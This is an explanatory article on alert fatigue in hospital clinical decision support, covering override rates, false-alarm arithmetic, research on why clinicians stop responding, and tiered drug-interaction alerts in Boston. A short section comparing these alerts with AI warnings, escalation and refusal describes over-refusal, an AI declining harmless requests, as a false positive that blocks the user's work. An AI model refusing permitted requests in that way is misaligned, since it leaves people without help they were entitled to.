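# What hospital alert fatigue teaches about warnings, escalation and refusal in AI systems

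## Alerts, overrides and what alert fatigue means

Alert fatigue is a sustained decline in how often people respond appropriately to safety messages, caused by too many messages or too many irrelevant ones. The term is most familiar from hospitals, where software checks clinicians' orders and shows a message when an order looks dangerous. Clinicians dismiss most of these messages. For about two decades, researchers have measured how often this happens, judged whether the dismissals were justified, and tested changes that might get clinicians to heed the important messages. Developers of AI systems face a related problem. A chatbot can answer a risky question without comment, add a warning, refer the user to a human, or decline, and a user who sees too many needless warnings may stop reading them.

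Alert fatigue in hospitals can do serious harm. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient safety website PSNet, describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the proper dose of an antibiotic. This happened largely because colleagues had told the doctor who placed the order to "just ignore the alerts". That advice was sound for most alerts. According to the primer, the vast majority of order-entry alerts have no clinical consequence, and clinicians should usually ignore them.

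### How software checks an order

When a clinician enters an order in an electronic health record, clinical decision support software compares it with the patient's test results, allergies and current drugs, and with a database of rules about drugs. Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and the doctor selects ibuprofen, which adds to the risk of bleeding. The database lists the pair, so a message called an alert appears while the doctor is still writing the order. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, an interaction alert explains the nature of the interaction and the harm that could follow, and often recommends monitoring, a different dose or stopping one of the drugs. Other rules check for allergies, duplicate drugs, unusual doses, or drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys.

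In the United States, a few leading hospitals built the first of these checks themselves in the 1990s and 2000s and adjusted them to their own patients. In one early randomized trial, 55% fewer medication errors went uncaught. A 2009 federal law then paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified records, and the second stage of that programme required them to switch on interaction and allergy checks. The share of non-federal acute care hospitals with a certified record rose from 59% to 97% between 2013 and 2014. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, traces this history and adds that most checks now come from vendors and fit local practice less closely. The review found moderately strong evidence that the checks reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent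 injuries. Most studies of the benefits took place in different settings from studies of the harms, so the net benefit is hard to estimate.

The same rule can trigger a passive alert, an interruptive alert or a hard stop. A passive alert shows information on the screen, such as a note beside the order, and needs no response. An interruptive alert requires a response, typically a click or a stated reason for going ahead, before work can continue. A hard stop blocks the order, and the clinician cannot override it. Yale researchers quoted in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* also count an alert as a hard stop when a third party can lift the block. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes such an arrangement, in which the clinician has to call a pharmacist or specialist.

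Hospitals have some reason to prefer alerts that interrupt clinicians. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review, found support from randomized trials only for interruptive alerts. Every study of passive alerts in the review also reported good results, but none was randomized.

### Counting alerts and overrides

An override means continuing with an order unchanged after an alert. The acceptance rate is the share of alerts after which the clinician changes or cancels the order. Override and acceptance rates both depend on how long researchers track orders after the alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians who had dropped an order after an alert later entered it again. An analyst who looked only at the physician's first response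 would have counted these cases as acceptances.

Alert burden is the number of alerts per unit of work. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* examined 157,483 alerts on 2,004,069 medication orders, or about 7.9 alerts per 100 orders. TechTarget reports a similar estimate from the Yale team, that 6% to 8% of orders trigger an alert. Rates vary widely between health systems. Between 2016 and 2019, six pediatric systems ranged from about 1 to more than 17 interruptive alerts per 100 orders. Within each system, which staff seemed most burdened depended on whether analysts divided alerts by orders, patient visits or clinicians' working days.

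In the newest pooled estimate, from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. Its measure of heterogeneity was 100%, which means that nearly all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

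Reviews that include other kinds of alert find a similar spread. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. An older, often cited range is 49% to 96%.

### When an override is the right decision

A clinician may override a drug interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble, or because no better drug exists and the team will watch for side effects. To separate good overrides from bad ones, researchers ask physicians, pharmacists or nurses to review patients' charts and compare each decision with criteria drawn from guidelines.

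*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate and 40% inappropriate. Taken at face value, these figures mean clinicians heeded about 27 of every 100 alerts, rightly dismissed 44 and wrongly dismissed 29. The override rate combines the last two groups.

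The split also varies greatly by type of alert. The table compares the inpatient results with those of the outpatient study. Where the studies' own summaries omit figures, it uses those that Poly and colleagues compiled. A formulary alert suggests a drug from the institution's preferred list.

| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides, inpatients | Appropriate overrides, outpatients |
|---|---|---|
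| Duplicate drug | 98% | 82% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% | 92% |
| Formulary substitution | 82.5% | 57% |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 12% |
| Age-based suggestion | 26.4% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% | 12% |

An administrator who wanted fewer alerts could start with the duplicate-drug and allergy rules, since clinicians are nearly always right to dismiss those alerts. Cutting the kidney alerts based on their override rate would have been a mistake at this hospital.

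Shah, Amato and Garlo (2021), in *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides*, looked at a year of kidney-related medication alerts after the introduction of a commercial record system. Clinicians overrode every alert, but reviewers found that the alerts were nearly always inappropriate, so overriding them was nearly always the right response in that setting.

*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined more than 16,000 drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode nearly 96% of them, but chart reviewers found only 45.4% of those overrides appropriate. For high-priority interactions, clinicians overrode 87% of alerts, and the reviewers judged just 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. Patients had 5.1 adverse drug events (injuries from a medication) per 100 overrides.

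Overrides judged inappropriate seem to be linked to more harm. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues collected looked for adverse drug events, and all five reported more with inappropriate overrides. One research team found that, in intensive care, inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with an actual or potential injury.

Reviewers within a study largely agree on whether an override was appropriate, but the results vary widely between studies. Poly and colleagues report kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between reviewers and 0 is what chance would produce. Yet the share of interaction overrides that reviewers called appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%. Some of this variation must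 come from real differences in software and patients. Some probably comes from different criteria, since two reviewers can agree closely when applying a standard that another hospital would reject. The reasons clinicians enter at the time don't settle whether an override was appropriate either. The most common is "will monitor", which gives little indication of whether the clinician weighed the risk or just chose the quickest way past the message.

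### Rare dangers and false alarms

Many overrides are appropriate partly because most orders are safe. When the danger is rare, even a fairly accurate check will raise more false alarms than true ones.

The quantity that matters here is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real danger. It depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of safe orders that pass without one. The base rate is the share of all orders that are dangerous. Then:

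Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a check with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 orders, 10 of which are dangerous. It catches 9 of the dangerous orders and misses one, a false negative. It also raises an alert on 10% of the 990 safe orders, or 99 false positives. The clinician sees 108 alerts, of which 9 are right, so the positive predictive value is 8.3%.

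A clinician with perfect judgement would heed all 9 true alerts and dismiss all 99 false ones, for an override rate of 92%. A colleague who dismissed every alert without reading it would have a rate of 100%, only eight percentage points higher. The 92% rate also falls within the range that the systematic reviews report. An override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the alerts are right.

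Better sensitivity would barely raise the share of alerts that are right. If the check caught all 10 dangerous orders, the clinician would see 109 alerts and 9.2% would be right. Better specificity would help much more. At 99%, false positives fall from 99 to about 10, so about 19 alerts fire and 47.6% are right. The check still catches 9 dangerous orders. The perfect clinician would now override about 52% of alerts, so an override rate near 100% would be a clear sign of trouble.

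Applying the check only where danger is more common has a similar effect. If 100 of the 1,000 orders were dangerous, the original check, with 90% specificity, would produce 90 true alerts and 90 false ones.

Making an alert rule more specific often makes it less sensitive, because a rule that fires less readily can miss real dangers. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many needless alerts to accept for each error caught, taking into account how false alerts affect clinicians' responses to later true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false positives can make overriding a habit, leading clinicians to miss an alert that could have prevented harm.

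### Measuring the fatigue itself

The term "alert fatigue" is supposed to name that change in behaviour, but few researchers have measured it directly. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched for systematic reviews that set out how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, assuming that these would contain standard criteria. Of the 22 reviews they included, only one gave an operational definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. The others reported alert counts, override rates or acceptance rates without tying any of them to fatigue. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

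A count of alerts measures a suspected cause of fatigue, and an override rate mixes good decisions with bad. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue directly, as a statistically significant and sustained decrease in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences on how clinicians engage with alerts. An appropriate response can be an acceptance or an override, so a clinician who keeps correctly dismissing false alarms would not count as fatigued. The definition requires a sustained decrease and controls because a busy winter or a staff shortage could temporarily lower the rate without any fatigue.

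Ray and colleagues point out that in the outpatient study, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. They argue that clinicians who were simply worn out would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. The pattern fits better with clinicians underestimating the danger of interactions in particular, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed. If so, showing the severity of interactions more clearly might help more than making the alerts rarer, which could leave dangerous orders with no alert. The argument is suggestive but does not rule out fatigue, because clinicians could tire of one kind of alert while still reading the others.

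The proposed measure is untested, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, and it will take a lot of work to use, because someone has to judge repeatedly, by the same criteria, whether a large sample of responses was appropriate. A meaningful baseline is also hard to find in hospitals that have shown alerts for a decade or more, because clinicians there may have stopped paying attention long before anyone began to measure. A hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the record system gave no effective alerts, so staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A measure of decline would not detect a problem in that hospital either.

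Most of the published figures describe a single point in time. A pooled override rate of 79.8% shows that clinicians dismiss most interaction alerts, but not that they respond worse than they used to or that the number of alerts is the cause. Showing that requires studies that follow the same clinicians over time or change the alerts and measure the effect.

### The matching forms in AI systems

AI systems intervene in ways that roughly match the hospital forms. A warning is text in a system's output that states a risk and leaves the choice to the user, such as a line in a chatbot's answer about the danger of mixing two medicines. It is closest to a passive alert because the user need not respond, but it becomes an interruptive alert if the software makes the user click before going on. Escalation means directing the user to a human or an emergency service, or passing a decision to a human.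 If the system waits for that human's decision, escalation resembles a hard stop that only a pharmacist or other third party can lift. A helpline number that the user can scroll past is closer to a passive alert. Refusal means declining all or part of a request, and it corresponds to a hard stop that nobody can lift, at least within that conversation. Refusing a harmless request, known as over-refusal, is a false positive that blocks the user's work, and failing to intervene when a request is dangerous is a false negative.

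## Why clinicians stop responding: alerts in New York primary care

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why people stop responding to alerts: cognitive overload, desensitization and distrust. Each suggests a different remedy, so a hospital that gets the cause wrong may make the wrong changes.

Cognitive overload means that clinicians receive more information than they have time or attention to sort, so they miss important alerts among the unimportant ones. The remedy is to send fewer uninformative alerts or to lighten the surrounding work. Desensitization means that people respond less to an alert because they have seen it many times, even if it is accurate. A hospital could respond by retiring old alerts or varying how they look. Distrust develops when clinicians find that most alerts are wrong or irrelevant and assume the next one will be too. The remedy is to make alerts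 more accurate.

More than one explanation can be true, and a single false alarm can both take up clinicians' attention and reduce their trust. But the explanations predict different patterns. If overload is the cause, clinicians should respond less when many alerts arrive together. If desensitization is the cause, their response rate to a new alert should start high and then decline. If distrust is the cause, their response rate should depend on the share of alerts that are correct, even when there are few alerts.

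### The New York study

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested the first two explanations at the Institute for Family Health, a network of health centers serving mostly low-income patients in and around New York City. The study used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners). The clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts over 430,803 patient visits.

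The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record and recommended care such as a vaccine, a cancer screening or a blood test for diabetes. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the linked set of orders. The drug alerts warned of interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

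To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians' acceptance rates with how much work they did, how complex it was, and how many of their alerts were probably uninformative. They measured the amount of work by yearly patients and visits, and its complexity by alerts per visit and how many illnesses the patients had. Judging more than a million alerts by hand was impractical, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A repeat was an alert the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

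Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). This is a relative fall, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats (5% to 14%). Acceptance differed little with workload. Clinicians with more patients than the median accepted 20.7% of reminders, and those with fewer accepted 21.7%.

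Part of the fall in acceptance as the share of repeats rose could be arithmetic. Once clinicians had overridden a reminder, they overrode 87.9% of its later repeats for the same patient, so receiving more repeats could lower a clinician's average acceptance rate even if they read every new reminder as carefully as before. At the typical share of repeats, this effect would lower acceptance by about 7% for each five-percentage-point rise in that share if clinicians never accepted a repeat, and by less if they accepted some. The estimated fall was 10%, although its confidence interval includes 7%.

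Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. This finding also fits poorly with overload, which should have lowered acceptance because every alert takes some attention. Ancker and colleagues suspect the cause was an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took.

To test for desensitization, the researchers tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six reminders introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. The drop probably came from patients saying later in the season that they had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

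Six reminders are a small sample, and the test could detect desensitization only if responses to a new reminder declined over time. The network had used the same record system since 2003, so clinicians who were already tired of reminders might have paid little attention to a new one from its first day, and the graph would then show no decline. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that such heavy exposure may have hidden some effects.

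### Why the drug alerts reveal less

Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance had almost no room to fall further (a floor effect). At an acceptance rate of 0.3%, close to the average in the study, a clinician who sees 1,000 drug alerts a year accepts three of them. A 30% fall would mean accepting about one fewer, which is very hard to distinguish from chance.

The estimates for drug alerts pointed the same way as those for reminders. Acceptance was 16% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 3% higher. The lack of statistical significance is therefore only weak evidence that repeats don't matter for drug alerts. The data also cannot show why these clinicians stopped responding to drug alerts, because they had largely stopped before the study began.

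Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, after adjustment for patient complexity and the share of alerts that were repeats. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology. The number of alerts is only one influence on how people respond.

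### Does response fall over time?

*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) provides the most direct evidence against a fatigue effect. Bryant and colleagues examined four days of orders in a large teaching hospital system, where 461 physicians saw 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts and overrode 93% of them. Physicians who saw more alerts did not override a significantly larger share, and the number of alerts explained only 3% of the variation in override rates. They concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the overrides. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential earlier review that found no relationship between alert volume and override rates across studies.

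Four days is too short to show whether physicians had become less responsive over months or years. The average physician also saw only about five alerts. With 93% overridden, most would have accepted none or one, so individual rates are very noisy. The floor effect in the New York drug alerts applies here too. But the study casts doubt on the idea that physicians override alerts because they see too many in a day, since these physicians averaged 1.3 a day and still overrode nearly all of them.

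Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find a decline in responses. They followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as software prompted them to refer patients to a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7% with each time period, from about 50% to about 35% according to Ancker and colleagues. This decline is consistent with desensitization. The physicians had been randomly assigned to receive the alerts, but the decline is a trend within that group, so randomization does not establish its cause. Physicians may have referred their most suitable patients early, leaving less reason to respond later.

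A larger study followed one alert for about three and a half years at UCLA Health, an academic health system in California. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 55,649 visits at which a patient's questionnaire indicated at least mild depression. A passive alert then gave the physician options to record a diagnosis, open guidance, or note that the patient was already in treatment, had been referred or had declined help. These options covered most reasonable responses, so a fall in the alert's use is better evidence of fewer appropriate responses than an ordinary override rate would be, although physicians could still treat depression without using the alert.

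At first, physicians used the depression alert at 50% to 60% of visits. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts at the same visits doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. Use of the depression alert then fell over many months, starting before a major software upgrade that November and the pandemic shutdown in March 2020.

The number of alerts a physician had seen in the previous 90 days mattered more than the number at the current visit. After adjustment for differences between physicians and patients, physicians who had seen fewer than 125 alerts used the depression alert at 39% of visits, compared with 42% for those who had seen 125 to 333 and 20% for those who had seen more than 720. Use fell from 35% at visits with no other alerts to 30% at visits with three or more.

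Murad and colleagues still found the link with recent exposure when they compared each physician with themselves at different times, so it does not merely reflect unresponsive physicians who happened to receive many alerts. But physicians who see more patients also see more alerts, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of recent visits. Some of the apparent effect of alerts could therefore come from being busy, although the New York study found no effect of workload.

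The UCLA results also show a limit of the New York test for desensitization. Ancker and colleagues tracked how long each reminder had been in use, which could miss the effect of exposure to other alerts. At UCLA, physicians responded less to a relevant alert as their total exposure to other alerts grew. Desensitization to alerts in general or distrust learned from less useful alerts could explain this, and the UCLA study cannot separate the two.

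### False alarms in the laboratory

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers gave 138 students a demanding task and set the alarms that sounded during it to be true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

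When people can't tell true alarms from false ones, matching produces more errors than always making the choice that is more likely to be right, even though matching feels like a sensible compromise. Suppose 30% of alarms are true. Someone who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 30% is right about 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range of reliability in four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant and decided whether to act on alarms about faulty products. The researchers randomly assigned them to alarms that were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The students learned how reliable their alarms were through practice, and the researchers then told them the actual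 figures. By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms in the 10% group and to almost all of them in the 70% and 90% groups.

The averages again looked like probability matching, but individual students behaved differently. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

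This experiment separates the effect of distrust from the effect of the number of alarms. The simulated system caught 80% of faulty products and raised a false alarm on 40% of good ones, and the researchers varied the alarms' reliability by changing how many products were faulty. These settings imply about 42 alarms per 100 products in the 10% reliability group and about 73 in the 90% group. The students ignored the most alarms in the 10% group, which received the fewest.

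The students in this task lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake, but in a hospital, missing a dangerous order can do far more harm than stopping needlessly. If a miss is *k* times as harmful as a needless stop, acting on every alert is better than ignoring them all whenever the positive predictive value is above 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). The first worked example in the previous section had 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, so acting on every alert would be better only if a miss were more than 11 times as harmful as a needless stop. That is surely true for a drug combination that could kill a patient, but it may not be for one that causes mild nausea.

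Clinicians can also check an alert against the patient's chart. When Manzey and colleagues let participants check whether an alarm was true, they became far less likely to ignore alarms. This held even when checking took more effort, but the results changed when participants had an additional task. Overload and distrust may therefore interact, since a clinician who doubts an alert but has time to check it can still catch a real danger.

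### Nurses and monitor alarms

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) used video to measure how quickly nurses at a children's hospital responded. The study recorded 36 nurses caring for 40 patients over 210 hours. It counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and only 1.0% on the general ward.

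The researchers then measured how long nurses outside the room took to check on the patient after a potentially critical alarm. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
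| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These are estimates from a statistical model. In both units, response times in the two higher groups were significantly longer than in the lowest, but did not differ significantly from each other. Distrust could explain the pattern, because a nurse who has repeatedly found nothing wrong with a patient has reason to expect the same next time.

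The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how sick the patients were. Slow responses could also have raised the alarm count, rather than the reverse, because a loose sensor may keep setting off alarms until a nurse who is busy elsewhere arrives to fix it. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a larger study from the same research programme, again found that responses were slow, averaging more than 10 minutes, and that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable.

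The delay appears much smaller in emergency departments. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analyzed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish departments. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds, and this time rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour. The urban and academic departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour, so doubling that number would add about one second for high-severity alarms and about 25 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff in these departments seem to have kept responding to the serious alarms and let the minor ones wait.

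### Which explanation fits best

Distrust has the strongest experimental support, because changing how often alarms were right changed how often people responded. The experiments used students and simulated dangers, but the field results are consistent with the same process. Clinicians in New York accepted fewer reminders when more of the reminders were repeats, and nurses responded more slowly when a patient's recent alarms had needed no action.

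Overload probably also contributes. Besides the New York results, Ancker and colleagues cite a randomized trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. The number of patients a clinician sees seems to matter less than the number of uninformative messages per patient. The evidence is weakest for desensitization to a single alert. Responses declined in the trial-recruitment study, but they did not convincingly decline for any of the six New York reminders.

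All the field evidence on what causes the decline is observational. The New York clinicians who received more reminders also had different patients from those who received fewer. No one checked whether their overrides were appropriate, so some of the lower acceptance may have reflected sound judgement. Ray and colleagues also note that earlier studies found inconsistent links between the number of alerts and acceptance.

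Timing is another possible cause. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Most of the New York reminders also appeared when a chart was opened, so even a reminder that was accurate, new and the only one on the screen could still have come at the wrong time.

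Ancker and colleagues suggest that hospitals start by showing each clinician fewer repeat alerts for the same patient. This should help under either of the better-supported explanations, because it would reduce overload and remove alerts that are probably uninformative. Cutting alerts regardless of their accuracy is riskier. It would also reduce overload, but if the remaining alerts were wrong as often as before, clinicians would have no more reason to trust them.

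## Tiered drug alerts in Boston hospitals and their loss in a software change

Besides cutting the number of alerts, a hospital can tier them by severity, so that a warning about a deadly drug combination looks different from one about a minor combination. Partners HealthCare, a group of hospitals and clinics in Boston, introduced tiered drug interaction alerts in 2001. In 2015 one of its hospitals moved to commercial software that interrupted clinicians for every interaction, and researchers compared how clinicians responded before and after the change.

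### Three tiers in the older system

Brigham and Women's Hospital, a teaching hospital in the Partners group, began showing drug interaction alerts for inpatients in 1996. Every alert interrupted the order, and clinicians could override it by typing a reason. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes the tiered version that followed, for which a committee assigned each drug pair to one of three levels. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of each level from the group's outpatient record system.

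The top tier held a very small number of drug pairs that patients should never take together. One was the antidepressant phenelzine with the stimulant dextroamphetamine, which together can raise blood pressure dangerously. Alerts in this tier were hard stops, so the clinician could not continue without dropping one of the drugs.

The middle tier held drug pairs that could cause serious harm but that a clinician might have good reason to combine. For example, the antibiotic clarithromycin can raise levels of the heart drug digoxin until they are toxic. An alert interrupted the order, and the clinician had to cancel a drug or give a reason for keeping both, such as "will monitor as recommended".

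Most drug pairs were in the bottom tier, including the acid reducer omeprazole with the antifungal voriconazole. The software showed only a passive notice on the ordering screen for these pairs.

Paterno counted 16,603 interaction alerts over a year in 31 primary care practices. Of these, 73 were hard stops, 3,770 were middle-tier alerts, and 12,760 were passive notices. If every alert had interrupted the order, clinicians would have faced more than four times as many interruptions.

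Clinicians accepted 46% of the middle-tier alerts, but the rate varied widely with the drugs involved. They accepted 91% of alerts about sumatriptan with zolmitriptan, two migraine drugs of the same class, and 28% of those about voriconazole with tacrolimus, which suppresses the immune system. All these alerts had the same form, so clinicians were evidently responding to the content as well as the form.

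The reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts were less informative. For one drug pair, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant, they chose "will adjust dose as recommended" 27 times. When Paterno reproduced the alert with a simulated patient, it contained no dose recommendation.

### Two hospitals, one with tiers

The primary care figures had no comparison group. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) provided one by comparing inpatient alerts at two academic hospitals over the same year, starting in February 2004. Both hospitals used the same service to check for interactions, but only one displayed the results in tiers. According to Paterno's earlier plan for the study, the hospital with tiers was Massachusetts General and the other was Brigham and Women's, whose inpatient system still had none.

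The study covered 71,350 alerts. Clinicians accepted 29% at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other.

| Severity of interaction | Accepted, tiered hospital | Accepted, untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

Acceptance of top-tier alerts was 100% because the hard stop forced clinicians to drop one of the drugs whether or not they had read the alert, so the figure doesn't measure their attention. It does show that the hard stop prevented many dangerous orders, since clinicians at the untiered hospital overrode about two-thirds of the same class of alerts. Hard stops can also delay urgent treatment, which is one reason Partners used them sparingly. They had little effect on the overall acceptance rate, because the top tier made up only 0.2% of alerts, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like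 Surfin' the Web* (2009).

The middle tier is a fairer test of attention because clinicians at both hospitals could override these alerts. Those at the tiered hospital accepted nearly three times as large a share, though overriding was probably no harder there. According to Paterno's earlier account, clinicians typed a reason in the untiered system, while in the tiered version they could type one or pick one from a list.

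The investigators' conference slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attributed the gap to less alert fatigue from fewer interruptive alerts. That is plausible, but tiering also makes the remaining interruptions stand out, and the study cannot separate the two effects. It also compared different clinicians and patients at two hospitals, so some of the gap may be unrelated to tiering.

### The change of software in 2015

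Brigham and Women's outpatient clinics used the tiered system until the end of May 2015, when the hospital switched all its clinics and wards to health-record software from Epic, a large vendor. The hospital also replaced its own list of drug interactions, which pharmacists and physicians had refined over about two decades, with a much larger commercial list that it barely customized. Wright and colleagues studied 3,277 clinicians, comparing the last six months of the old outpatient system with the first six months of the new one.

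Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 per 100 orders to about 11. Total alerts, including those for allergies, doses and other problems, rose from about 9 per 100 orders to about 36. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for top-tier interaction alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for middle-tier ones.

The fall in the top tier came mostly from losing the hard stop. The new software still labelled interactions by severity, with different colours and icons, but every alert interrupted the clinician and could be overridden. According to Wright and colleagues, Epic did not support hard stops or passive alerts for interactions at the time.

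The extra alerts produced few extra changes to orders. Clinicians saw about nine more interruptive interaction alerts per 100 orders in the new system, but acceptance across all such alerts fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. Multiplying these rates by the number of alerts gives about 0.6 accepted alerts per 100 orders in the old system and about 0.7 in the new one.

A larger list could lower the acceptance rate even if clinicians were just as attentive, because they could rightly dismiss added alerts that were less important. To check this, Wright and colleagues looked at drug pairs that triggered alerts in both systems. The table shows six of the most common pairs.

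| Drug pair | Tier | Accepted, old system | Accepted, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin and tizanidine | Top | 56 of 56 (100%) | 8 of 37 (21.6%) |
| Clarithromycin and simvastatin | Top | 44 of 44 (100%) | 11 of 61 (18.0%) |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | Middle | 133 of 419 (31.7%) | 61 of 341 (17.9%) |
| Levofloxacin and warfarin | Middle | 71 of 265 (26.8%) | 16 of 161 (9.9%) |
| Citalopram and omeprazole | Middle | 212 of 716 (29.6%) | 158 of 1,773 (8.9%) |
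| Amlodipine and simvastatin | Middle | 125 of 608 (20.6%) | 139 of 2,391 (5.8%) |

The acceptance rate fell for every pair, so the larger list cannot fully explain the drop. But the drop is harder to interpret for some pairs than for others. Alerts about amlodipine with simvastatin nearly quadrupled although total orders stayed about the same, and clinicians accepted slightly more of them than before (139 against 125). Wright and colleagues could not explain why the number of alerts for a single pair changed. If the new system repeated alerts about the same prescriptions, the acceptance rate would fall even if clinicians were just as careful.

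Better evidence comes from alerts about ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that can cause serious bleeding when taken with warfarin. The number of alerts about this combination fell somewhat, but the number that clinicians accepted fell by more than half. The combination was equally dangerous under both systems, so the cause probably lies in how the new software presented the alert or in what surrounded it.

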